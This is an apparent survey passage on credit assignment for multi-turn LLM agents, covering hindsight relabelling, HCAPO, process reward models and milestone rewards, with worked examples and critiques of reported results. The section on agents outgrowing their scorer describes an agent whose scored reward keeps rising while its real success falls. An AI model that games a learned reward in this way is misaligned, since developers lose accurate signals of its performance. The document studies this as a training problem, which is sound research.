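| AgentHER without its confidence filter | 22.3% | 15.0% |
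| Full AgentHER | 26.5% | 2.9% |

Accurate goals help, but random goals still produced 2.6 points of the 8.7-point gain, perhaps because the agent got more practice with the websites and the format of its actions.

Part of the training uses DPO, with the attempt under its new goal as the better example and the same attempt under its old goal as the worse one. The usual derivation of DPO doesn't cover such pairs, because it requires both examples to share a prompt. Even so, leaving out the DPO training lowered success to 24.0 per cent.

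Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, rewrite the steps as well as the goal. Their method, ECHO, stores the result in the agent's memory and doesn't change the model's parameters. In one case, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, and ECHO wrote a route to the star. When Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of these invented routes, 34 led to the goal. Two contained impossible steps, and in the other four the agent strayed from the instructions.

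ECHO's average reward in that grid world was 80 per cent higher than a basic agent's. When the task was to gather information from simulated colleagues, ECHO was less accurate than Reflexion, an older method that stores general notes about past failures.

Other methods test or use the new goals differently. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reruns the agent in the environment to check whether it can do the rewritten task. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses relabelling in reinforcement learning for robots, crediting an attempt under the instruction it fulfilled.

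### When the new goal is true but misleading

Ding accepts a new goal if the agent's observations support every factual claim in it and both models are confident that the attempt achieves it. This rules out false goals, but the attempt may still be a poor way to reach the accepted goal.

Suppose a shop has a button that buys one of 100 products at random. An agent presses it in 100 attempts, and the trainer changes the goal of each attempt to whatever product arrived. The relabelled data contain 100 successes and no failures, although the button delivers any particular product only 1 per cent of the time. The bias arises because the trainer chooses the goal after seeing the result. Hindsight experience replay (HER) also keeps every attempt under its original goal, but with equal numbers of original and relabelled attempts, the button would still appear to work about half the time.

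Relabelling can also fill the data with easy goals. If an agent lists the files and then gives up on fixing a bug, its attempt can be relabelled as a success at listing files. Ding instructs the model to match the difficulty of the original request, and reports that the new goals covered 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for the successful attempts. This shows more variety but doesn't measure difficulty. The benefit shrank quickly when Ding repeated the process with the improved agent's own failures. The first round added 8.7 points, the second 1.4 and the third 0.3.

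A relabelled attempt still contains the detours the agent took while pursuing its old goal, and an agent that imitates the attempt may learn them. ECHO can remove the detours, but the edited route is untested until an agent tries it.

### How the outcome changes the odds of an action

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, keep the goal and compare two probabilities. One is the policy, π(a | s). The other, h(a | s, outcome), is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given how the attempt ended. By Bayes' rule,

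h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s) = P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s)

A ratio above 1 means that the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference.

Suppose that at turn 2 of the bug-fixing example, the agent runs the failing test 20 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses at an edit. The agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time after running the test and 22.5 per cent of the time after guessing, so its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.30.

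| Action | π | h, given success | Ratio | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test | 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.00 × 0.30 = 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Guess | 0.80 | 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 | −0.075 |

The 0.30 is an average over all attempts from this state, whichever action they took, so every attempt contributes to the estimate for both actions. To credit only the action that the agent took, Harutyunyan and colleagues use a different factor:

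credit = (1 − π/h) × return

If an attempt succeeds, running the test gets a credit of 1 − 0.20/0.40 = +0.50, and guessing gets 1 − 0.80/0.60 = −0.33. If it fails, either action gets zero. Averaged over successes and failures, the credit is +0.30 for running the test and −0.075 for guessing, which are the correct advantages. A guess that works therefore becomes less likely, whereas uniform credit would reinforce it.

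The difficulty is that the trainer has to learn h from finished attempts. When the outcome is only success or failure, h equals π times the action's value divided by the state's value, so learning it is no easier than learning those values. Using later states as the outcome can reduce noise, because rewards unrelated to the action drop out of its credit. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that their methods worked on a set of small illustrative tasks. However, hindsight credit couldn't separate skill from luck in Li, Lee and Bareinboim's later SkillLuck test.

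Small errors in h can also change the credit a lot. If the model estimated h for the guess as 0.05 instead of 0.60, the credit for a successful guess would be −15. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses how to estimate this ratio stably.

### HCAPO

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates h with the agent's own model instead of training another one. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. HCAPO scores only these recorded actions, although Zhang's survey says that it generates alternative continuations.

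If ℓ̄ is the average log-probability of an action's tokens under the new prompt, then

score = exp(ℓ̄ / 5)

ρ = score / average score in the attempt, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2

Q = ρ × 0.95^(T − t) × R

credit = GRPO advantage + ω × (Q − group mean) / group standard deviation

T is the number of turns and R is the final reward. The weight ω is normally 1. In successful attempts, HCAPO sets the second term to zero if it is negative.

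HCAPO's ratio ρ differs from the one that Harutyunyan and colleagues defined. Their ratio compares an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, while HCAPO compares the action's probability given the outcome with those of other actions in the same attempt. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.95 either way, and knowing the outcome raises a crucial action's probability from 0.05 to 0.20. Under the original definition, the ratio is 1 for the routine action and 4 for the crucial one. If these are one-token actions and the only turns in the attempt, HCAPO gives them 1.15 and 0.85, wrongly ranking the routine action higher. Scoring each action a second time without the outcome would allow the original comparison.

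HCAPO also multiplies the ratio by the return from attempts that took the action, which counts the action's effect twice. With the true ratio from the earlier table, running the test would have a value of 2 × 0.60 = 1.20, but a chance of success can't exceed 1. The limits on ρ reduce this error.

When an attempt fails and R is 0, ρ has no effect, so HCAPO can't pick out the useful turns. In a successful attempt, the bad edit at turn 3 would get at least as much credit as under GRPO.

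Despite these problems, the reported success rates are high:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| HCAPO with smoothing | 87.2 | 96.9 | not reported | not reported |

Tan and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO figures from Feng and colleagues' paper. On search questions, they report averages of 44.3 per cent with a 3B model and 48.3 per cent with a 7B model, but the unweighted averages of the seven listed scores are 43.5 and 47.3. GiGPO's averages are 42.1 and 47.2.

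Increasing ω from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1 raised the smaller model's ALFWorld success from 72.8 to 79.7, 84.4 and 87.0 per cent. The figure for ω = 0 is the copied GRPO result. More importantly, no test fixes ρ at 1, so it isn't clear whether the hindsight scores caused the improvement. Even without them, the discount would make the second term favour short successful attempts. Over ten turns, the discount changes Q by a factor of 1.67, while ρ can change it by a factor of at most 1.5. The discount might also explain why HCAPO's agents finished WebShop tasks in about 5.8 turns, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

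Smoothing averages each turn's Q with the next turn's. Tan and colleagues added it because the model, which was better at recognizing actions that resembled the goal, sometimes gave low scores to necessary preparatory steps, such as going to a place or opening a container.

### Running the alternative

According to Zhang's survey, two other methods, C3 and CCPO, estimate what would have happened without a particular turn, and C3 does this by having a model imagine the result. But according to their own papers, both methods run the alternative, and both are for teams of agents.

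*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents C3. In a team where one agent writes a plan and another solves the problem, C3 returns to the moment before the plan, samples several plans and lets the other agent finish from each. A plan's credit is its average reward minus the average for the other plans. C3 thus applies the same kind of branching as VinePPO to messages. The credit estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the trainer redraws any random parts correctly.

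To test the credit C3 assigns, Chen and colleagues estimated each plan's value from 16 fresh continuations. C3 ranked the plans using four continuations each, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with these estimates. That is close to the 0.73 correlation between two separate sets of 16. A critic trained on C3's data had a correlation of only 0.29. Training with C3 gave a score of 82.8 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 74.5 for a method that gives both agents the same credit.

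Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, remove a whole agent. Their method, CCPO, has a "Thinker" that reasons about a problem and a "Solver" that answers it. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's reward when it works alone. (The unrelated *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026), which assigns credit to single steps, has the same abbreviation.)

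C3 and CCPO can give the same message opposite credit. Suppose the Solver succeeds 70 per cent of the time alone, 60 per cent with the Thinker's usual messages and 65 per cent with one particular message. CCPO gives that message −0.05 on average, because the Solver does better alone. C3 gives it +0.05, because the Solver does better with it than with the Thinker's usual messages. Both methods give the Thinker the same expected gradient, because the Solver's success rate when working alone doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote and so acts as a baseline. The difference matters when comparing credit between agents.

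With GRPO, CCPO beat shared rewards by 1.0 to 2.2 points on the main mathematics test for all four models, but with a different training algorithm, one model's score fell from 87.0 to 84.4. CCPO also used extra computation.

### Why a plausible story isn't a test

A model that reads a successful log can usually suggest a reason why each turn helped. If the coding agent read the project's documentation before fixing the bug, the model may conclude that reading it made the fix possible. But the log would look the same if the agent would have found the right line anyway, in which case reading the documentation contributed nothing.

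The ratio h/π avoids this mistake when h reflects how often each action actually led to success from the same full state. A prompted model instead predicts what a successful agent would do. Its probabilities may also shift just because the prompt is unfamiliar, a problem Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers can test the explanation by restoring an earlier state and running new continuations from it, for example 16 that start by reading the documentation and 16 that start with a different action. This comparison is imprecise for a single turn. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the difference in success rates has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

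Testing many turns together is much more informative. A trainer could branch at the 100 turns HCAPO scores highest and the 100 it scores lowest, then compare the average effects of the two groups. With 16 continuations for each action, this takes 6,400 continuations and reduces the standard error from sampling to about 2.5 points. Tan and colleagues don't report such a test, so HCAPO's training results are the only evidence that its scores measure credit.

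## Can a model trained to judge steps supply the reward?

HCAPO gets its scores from the agent's own model, which was not trained to judge steps. An alternative is to train a separate model to judge them, called a process reward model. Its scores can serve as rewards while the agent is being trained, or help the agent choose between actions after training.

A process reward model may predict whether a step is correct, how likely the agent is to succeed after it, or how much progress the step made. In the bug-fixing example, these targets come apart:

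| Turn | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the files | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2. Finds the function at fault | Yes | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| 3. Edits the wrong line | No | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 4. Repairs the right line | Yes | 0.85 | +0.40 |
| 5. Tests, tidies up and submits | Yes | 1 | +0.15 |

Only progress works as credit, meaning how much a step changes the agent's chance of success. Rewarding correctness would credit listing the files, which is correct but makes no progress. Rewarding the chance of success after each step would give the bad edit more credit than listing the files, because the agent made the edit from a better position.

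### Labels from people and from sampling

The idea comes from mathematics, where a step is usually either valid or not. The first large dataset of step labels, PRM800K, has human labels for about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions, according to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

Math-Shepherd replaces human labelers with sampling. As *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the method samples several continuations from a step and labels the step 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 otherwise. With 16 continuations per turn, this rule would almost certainly give all five turns of the bug fix a label of 1. Even after the bad edit, the chance that all 16 continuations fail is below one in 10,000.

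*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, that an incorrect step can still lead to success. It compares how well models find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, scored out of 100. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd labels scored 28.9, and one trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. GPT-5.4-Instruct, with no special training, scored 79.4.

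Their own scorer reasons in text, labels each step and predicts whether the whole solution is right. Training rewards only the prediction about the whole solution, yet a 4-billion-parameter version scored 85.2 at finding errors. For tool-using agents, the same method raised the accuracy of finding the first error only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent. Their theory predicts a weaker effect where the correctness of the steps doesn't determine the outcome.

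### Why tool actions are harder to label

Xi and colleagues argue that an agent's actions often aren't clearly right or wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong link can go back at once, and one that has to log in before commenting must first leave the page it wants to comment on, which looks like a step backwards.

Fan, Ye and colleagues therefore added a neutral label for reasonable steps that achieve little, such as following a valid link that turns out to be dead. Their annotators labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1 per cent of them. Depending on the dataset, 26 to 64 per cent of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and 4 to 14 per cent of those in successful attempts were wrong.

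These labels differ from advantages, though. Once the agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. A step can therefore get −1 even if it is the best one available.

### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues drop correctness and train their scorer, AgentPRM, on the other two targets, which they call promise and progress. If Mₜ is the score for the action at turn t and Q̂ₜ is the estimated chance of success after it, the loss is

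½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The first term trains the model to estimate promise, and the second trains it to estimate progress. In a deterministic environment with a reward only at the end, the value of the previous action equals the value of the current state, so the change in Q̂ is the advantage of the current action. When tools are unpredictable, the change also includes the effect of chance in their results.

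The estimates come from temporal-difference learning. Without discounting, the target for turn t is

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where δₜ = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁, λ is 0.95 and the actual reward takes the place of the final score. If the scores are already accurate, the target for the bad edit in the successful attempt is 0.60 − 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.95² × 0.15, or about 0.97. Failed attempts give much lower targets, and the average is the true 0.45. A critic can learn in the same way, but AgentPRM scores an action before the environment replies, so it can compare actions that the agent hasn't yet carried out.

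Labels in the style of Math-Shepherd needed 1.9 times as many sampled tokens as the paper's own labels on WebShop, and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks. The "over 8×" saving in the paper's abstract refers to sampling at run time. The paper's labels also produced a better scorer. In the widest search on WebShop, a 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded 76.0 per cent of the time with that scorer, compared with 70.5 per cent with the one trained on Math-Shepherd-style labels.

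### Reading advantage from two models

A trainer may not need step labels. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that a model trained by reinforcement learning and the reference model it started from give to an action. The paper calls the log of the ratio of these two probabilities the progress advantage.

To see why it measures advantage, suppose that training maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference. Let Q*(s, a) be the best total the agent can expect after action a, averaged over the environment's replies and with later penalties subtracted. In state s, the best policy maximizes

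Σₐ π(a | s) [Q*(s, a) − β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s))]

The solution has the same form as in DPO, with Q* in place of the reward:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q*(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Putting this back into the sum gives a maximum of β log Z(s), which is the value of the state, V*(s). Taking logs of the solution then gives

β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Suppose training raises the probability of running the failing test from 0.20 to 0.50 and lowers that of guessing from 0.80 to 0.50. With β = 0.2, the advantages are +0.18 and −0.09. Unlike ordinary advantages, they average slightly above zero because V* has the penalty subtracted.

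The proof assumes that training found the best policy for this objective, which Oh and colleagues concede is hard to check. It also needs the exact reference model, which developers rarely release. In a controlled Sokoban test, the method chose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. It always chose a successful attempt when it used the true reference model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 points when it used an earlier base model instead.

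Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, use such a ratio as a training reward. Their method, iStar, ranks attempts by final reward and trains a second model on pairs of better and worse attempts with the DPO loss. The reward for a step is

β log(π_φ(a | h) / π_old(a | h))

where π_φ is the second model, π_old is the previous version of the agent and h is the history. iStar standardizes these rewards over all the steps in a group and adds them, with a weight, to the usual advantage for the whole attempt.

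The DPO loss depends only on the sum of the step rewards in each attempt, so, as in return decomposition, different ways of dividing that sum among the steps can fit the same data. Also, unless the environment is deterministic, one attempt may beat another because of a lucky reply from the environment, and the second model may then credit the agent's actions for the better result.

### Judges and rubrics

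A general-purpose language model can also judge steps without extra training. *AgentRM* (2025) compares this approach with two others. How much the model must read depends on when it judges. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, judging every turn of a 100-turn attempt as it happens means reading about 5 million tokens, unless the judge can reuse earlier computation. Reading the finished attempt once takes only 100,000 tokens, but the ending may then influence the judge's labels.

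Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on their agent benchmark and found that the models favoured positive labels and had trouble telling neutral steps from wrong ones. Three strong models agreed with the final human labels on only 67 to 72 per cent of steps, even though the annotators could consult those models' labels. Subtracting the average score during training would remove a uniform bias towards positive labels, but it would not stop a model from mistaking exploration for error, which could teach an agent to stop exploring.

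Rules or rubrics make the standard more explicit. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes an earlier scorer for coding agents, SWE-Shepherd, whose labels depend on file access, code changes, test results and repetition. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) have a model write a rubric for each software issue. The rubric covers which files should matter, what kind of edit to expect, whether the agent works in a sensible order and how many steps it should need. A second model learns to grade attempts against the rubric by training on pairs in which one attempt passed the tests and the other failed, or in which a judge preferred one.

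The training reward is based only on finished attempts, although the abstract describes it as feedback on intermediate steps. Let s be a rubric score between 0 and 1, and let γ be a number between ½ and 1 (not a discount factor). An attempt earns (1 − γ)s if it fails the tests and γ + (1 − γ)s if it passes. At γ = 0.8, failures earn at most 0.2 and passes at least 0.8.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo that separation. Suppose all eight attempts fail, four with a rubric score of 0.4 and four with 0.6. Their rewards are 0.08 and 0.12, but their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had passed with equal rubric scores. In such groups the agent learns from the rubric alone.

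### Choosing actions with the scores

At run time, the agent can propose several actions and carry out the one with the highest score. Xi and colleagues extended this on WebShop by keeping the eight best partial attempts and trying eight actions from each. Their 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 46.0 per cent of tasks after imitation training alone. Search raised this to 57.0 per cent with a scorer trained to predict final outcomes, and to 76.0 per cent with AgentPRM.

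More search helps only if the scorer is good. For a half-billion-parameter agent, widening the search from two attempts and two actions to eight of each cut success from 19.5 to 8.0 per cent with the outcome scorer but raised it from 30.5 to 62.5 per cent with AgentPRM. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) considers this kind of search impractical for agents because they can't know in advance what the environment will do.

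SWE-TRACE avoids the problem by executing only the best-scoring action at each step. On 500 real software issues, this raised a 30-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 63.5 to 71.2 per cent and the average time per issue from 22 to 37 minutes. Running several complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9 per cent but took 64 minutes. The scorer was trained on finished attempts, not the partial ones it has to judge here. The 4-billion-parameter agent gained only 1.8 points.

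Oh and colleagues used the progress advantage to pick one of eight finished attempts. Across four benchmarks, this raised a 9-billion-parameter agent's average success rate to 62.1 per cent, from an average of 54.7 per cent over all its attempts. Perfect selection would have reached 67.5 per cent, and selection by a trained 14-billion-parameter scorer reached 54.9 per cent. They chose a rule for combining the token scores for each task, but report that one fixed rule still beat the alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, predicted success better than the progress advantage for three of four agents on retail customer service, while the progress advantage predicted it better for three of four on airline bookings.

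### Training on the scores

Choudhury's method, which is also called AgentPRM, estimates the value of an action by averaging the results of all recorded attempts that took it in the same state. It then trains the agent to prefer high-scoring actions. Choudhury and Han and colleagues each tested one scorer in both roles:

| Agent and task | Without the scorer | After training on its scores | With the scorer also choosing actions |
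|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury, 3B, ALFWorld, first round | 64.9% | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| Han and colleagues, 4B, software issues | 36.2% | 38.9% | 40.7% |
| Han and colleagues, 30B, software issues | 61.1% | 63.5% | 71.2% |

For the software agents, the first column shows results from training on test results alone, so adding the rubric helped them resolve about a dozen more issues out of 500. Choudhury's original agent rose only to 67.9 per cent when the scorer chose its actions. The scorer helped more after the agent was trained, perhaps because the agent then proposed better actions.

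Averaged over three seeds, iStar raised success on WebShop from 77.4 to 86.5 per cent, and on a visual version of Sokoban from 86.3 to 91.7. GiGPO reached 84.1 on WebShop, and the gap between it and iStar is within the spread between runs. In single runs on WebShop, Liu and colleagues got 89.1 per cent when they standardized the step rewards and the final reward separately, and 81.3 when they added the two before computing advantages. They also report gains of 14 and 48 per cent in simulated conversations, but the scores rose by only 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, which are increases of about 2 and 7 per cent.

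### When the agent outgrows the scorer

Researchers usually test scorers on recorded attempts. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) gives the scorer a history and two possible next actions, then checks whether it prefers the correct one. Fan and colleagues' benchmark checks the scorer's label for every step and where it places the first error. Chen, Wang and Qu warn in *The Horizon Gap* (2026) that the scores used in training and evaluation may share assumptions about what counts as progress, in which case the evaluation could miss the scorer's mistakes.

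Even a scorer that is accurate on old attempts can fail once the agent changes, because an action's value depends on what the agent does next. The new agent also reaches situations missing from the scorer's training data, and training favours whichever actions the scorer overrates. If 16 actions are equally good and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest score will be about 0.18 too high on average. When the scorer is used only to pick an action at run time, that error affects one choice, but training on the scores makes the agent take the overrated action more often.

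Choudhury observed this result on ALFWorld with a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts. From training step 400 onward, the agent's success rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent while its score on validation data kept rising. Scores from several scorers trained on different parts of the data also kept rising, so comparing them did not reveal the decline. Retraining the scorer on the new agent's attempts helped. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate without help at run time rose from 64.9 to 88.1 per cent.

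With only 10,000 attempts, the success rate in another run dropped from 64 to 32 per cent before recovering. Choudhury steadied training by mixing the scorer's targets equally with advantages calculated for an older agent from 70,000 attempts, and success reached 82 per cent. iStar instead updates its second model at every training step, so the scorer always learns from recent attempts, but this requires training two models throughout.

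## How are milestones and partial progress turned into rewards?

A milestone is a checkable event that marks partial progress, such as a file appearing in the right folder or a failing test starting to pass. Milestones give a trainer a firmer basis for rewards than a learned scorer, which can raise an agent's scores while the agent gets worse, as happened with Choudhury's agent on household tasks. A program can often check a milestone without relying on a model's judgment, although someone still has to decide which events count.

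Some environments report milestones directly. ALFWorld reports when the agent has picked up or heated an object, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, reports completed subgoals. Software projects have unit tests, which T1's reward counted. In other environments, a language model can write subgoals or a checklist for each task, or the trainer can look for states that successful attempts have in common.

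### One invoice, three ways to pay

Suppose an office agent has to save a supplier's invoice, enter the amount in a ledger, record the manager's approval and schedule the payment. It succeeds only if all four are in order at the end. Here are four attempts under three payment rules:

| Attempt | 0.25 for each milestone when first reached | Fraction in order at the end | Full success only |
|---|---|---|---|
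| Completes everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Completes three, then schedules the wrong amount | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Saves the invoice and stops | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Completes all four, then overwrites the ledger entry | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

Rewarding only full success treats the three failures alike, and the agent would learn nothing from the group without the first attempt. The fraction ranks all four attempts sensibly, but it is a single number for the whole attempt. Rewarding milestones as they are reached shows which turn earned the reward. In the second attempt, the agent receives a reward after the approval but none after the wrong payment. However, this method gives the fourth attempt as much reward as the first.

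Partial credit can change which policy has the highest expected reward. Suppose a task has four milestones worth 0.25 each. A manual method always reaches three milestones and never the fourth, while a script reaches all four 60 per cent of the time and otherwise reaches none. The manual method's expected reward is 0.75 and the script's is 0.60, although only the script ever completes the task. An extra bonus for full success would have to exceed 0.25 to put the script ahead.

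### BEACON

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, use milestones to cut attempts into segments. Their method, BEACON, works like this:

1. Detect milestones from the environment's messages or page changes, and end a segment at each one.
2. Give every turn in a completed segment a reward of 0.95ᵏ, where k is the number of turns left until the milestone. Turns in an unfinished segment get nothing.
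3. Subtract the average reward per turn in that segment, taken over the attempts that reached the same milestone. This is the segment advantage.
4. Add it to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

The segment advantage is meant to keep later failures from reducing the credit given to good early turns. It assumes that how the agent reached a milestone has little effect on what happens afterwards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less accurate when early turns use up time or limited resources.

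In the bug-fixing example, the obvious milestone is the failing test's first pass, at turn 4. The table shows the segment advantage if no other attempt reaches this milestone, and if one other attempt reaches it in ten turns.

| Turn | Reward | Advantage, no other attempt | Advantage, one slower attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the files | 0.86 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 2. Finds the function at fault | 0.90 | −0.02 | +0.04 |
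| 3. Edits the wrong line | 0.95 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| 4. Repairs the right line | 1.00 | +0.07 | +0.14 |

The bad edit gets more credit than finding the function because the reward depends only on how close a turn is to the milestone. When only one attempt reaches the milestone, the advantages add up to zero, so that attempt gets no net credit for reaching it. The comparison mainly favours attempts that reach the milestone quickly.

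With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, Wang and colleagues report these success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 65.0 |
| BEACON | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| BEACON with half the milestones missing | 82.8 | 68.3 |
| BEACON with random cuts | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| BEACON, reward only on the milestone turn | 81.2 | 62.1 |
| BEACON, equal reward throughout a segment | 71.8 | 64.1 |
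| BEACON without the whole-attempt advantage | 23.4 | 67.9 |

Random cuts barely helped, so the location of the milestones matters. Without the whole-attempt advantage, the ALFWorld agent learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure.

The row with equal rewards should match GRPO, because every segment advantage is zero when all turns in a segment earn the same reward. It nearly does on ALFWorld, but it scores 7.3 points higher on WebShop. The GRPO figures are identical to those in Feng and colleagues' paper, and each method had one training seed, so part of BEACON's lead on WebShop may come from differences in set-up or from luck.

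On ALFWorld, BEACON improved most over GRPO on long tasks, scoring 92.9 per cent compared with 53.5. Those tasks are all of one type, which involves two objects, so the gain may depend on task type as well as length. On ScienceWorld, BEACON scored 45.3 per cent, compared with 25.8 for GiGPO and 21.1 for GRPO, but it also used the environment's subgoal reports.

### Subgoals for web agents

Websites rarely show whether an agent is making progress on a task, so *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to break the task into subgoals. If the task is to open the first item on a to-do list, for example, the subgoals are to log in, find the list, review it and open the item.

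The training method, MiRA, turns completed subgoals into a progress score between 0 and 1. The score rises in a straight line from one completed subgoal to the next, and the last rise continues until the attempt ends. If an attempt has three subgoals, completes the first two at turns 2 and 4 and ends at turn 9, its score is 0.17 at turn 1, 0.50 at turn 3 and 0.87 at turn 7. A second critic, separate from the one that predicts success, learns to predict this score, and the agent earns a reward proportional to each change in the prediction. Because the score rises in a straight line, the critic's target increases as much on a detour as on a useful turn in the same stretch.

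Wang and colleagues checked the subgoals against recorded attempts. When an agent completed every subgoal, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. But only 60 per cent of successful attempts completed every subgoal, because agents sometimes found a valid route that skipped one. The fraction of subgoals completed predicted success better, ranking a randomly chosen successful attempt above a randomly chosen failed one 84 per cent of the time.

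They tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 website tasks, with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4% |
| Imitation | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then DigiRL | 33.3% |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then MiRA | 43.0% |

DigiRL and WebRL are earlier reinforcement-learning methods. Imitation accounts for two thirds of the rise in success from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. MiRA completes 13 more tasks than WebRL. Without the progress critic, success levelled off at about 35 per cent, averaged over three runs. Changing the policy's loss function held it to about 33 per cent, and simplifying the advantage estimate held it to about 37 per cent, so the progress rewards are only one of several parts that matter.

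MiRA's agent got stuck in about 21 per cent of attempts, compared with 33 per cent after imitation alone. However, it stopped with a wrong result more often, in about 31 per cent of attempts. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that never reaches the first subgoal gets no help from the progress rewards.

### Detailed checks, paid once or at every turn

Subgoals are harder to define for an agent that talks to a user, since the task may include asking a sensible question or declining a request. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 to turn each recorded dialogue into a checklist, for about $0.10 per dialogue. Each item is a yes-or-no question with a pass condition, a weight, a pointer to evidence and a list of items that must come first. For example, the question may be whether the agent offered a cheaper van when the first one was over budget. During training, a smaller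 model judges the items and simulates the tools.

An item earns a reward only once, when the agent first satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues compared assigning that reward to the whole dialogue, to the agent's work on each user request, and to single turns. Rewarding single turns produced the fastest early gains but then the earliest and worst collapse, while rewarding the whole dialogue kept producing improvements. They settled on the principle "Sparse in assignment; Dense in criteria".

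The proposed explanation is that finer assignment lets the judge's errors into training more often, and GRPO's scaling then amplifies them. Another weakness of the turn-level version was that it credited an item to every earlier turn at which the agent could have been working on it, including turns spent on something else.

The table compares CM2 with imitation training on the same 8,000 dialogues, both from an 8-billion-parameter base model:

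| Benchmark | Imitation | CM2 |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| BFCL-V4, multi-turn tool use | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| BFCL-V4, web search | 13.5 | 27.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 55.3 | 68.2 |

These gains are large, but none of the baselines uses reinforcement learning with a single overall score, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the checklist.

In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about timing. Their search agent takes at most four turns, and a 120-billion-parameter judge rates each one. They compare three versions of PPO: one rewards only the final answer, one merges all rewards at the end, and one, which they call MT-PPO, gives each reward at its own turn.

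Across seven question-answering datasets, MT-PPO averaged 44.7 per cent exact matches, compared with 43.2 per cent for answer-only PPO. The merged version's listed scores, which come from another paper, average 41.9 per cent, although the table gives the average as 42.9. MT-PPO followed the required format 99.9 per cent of the time, and answer-only PPO 89.5 per cent. Badly formatted answers can't be scored properly, so better formatting may explain some or all of MT-PPO's 1.5-point gain over answer-only PPO.

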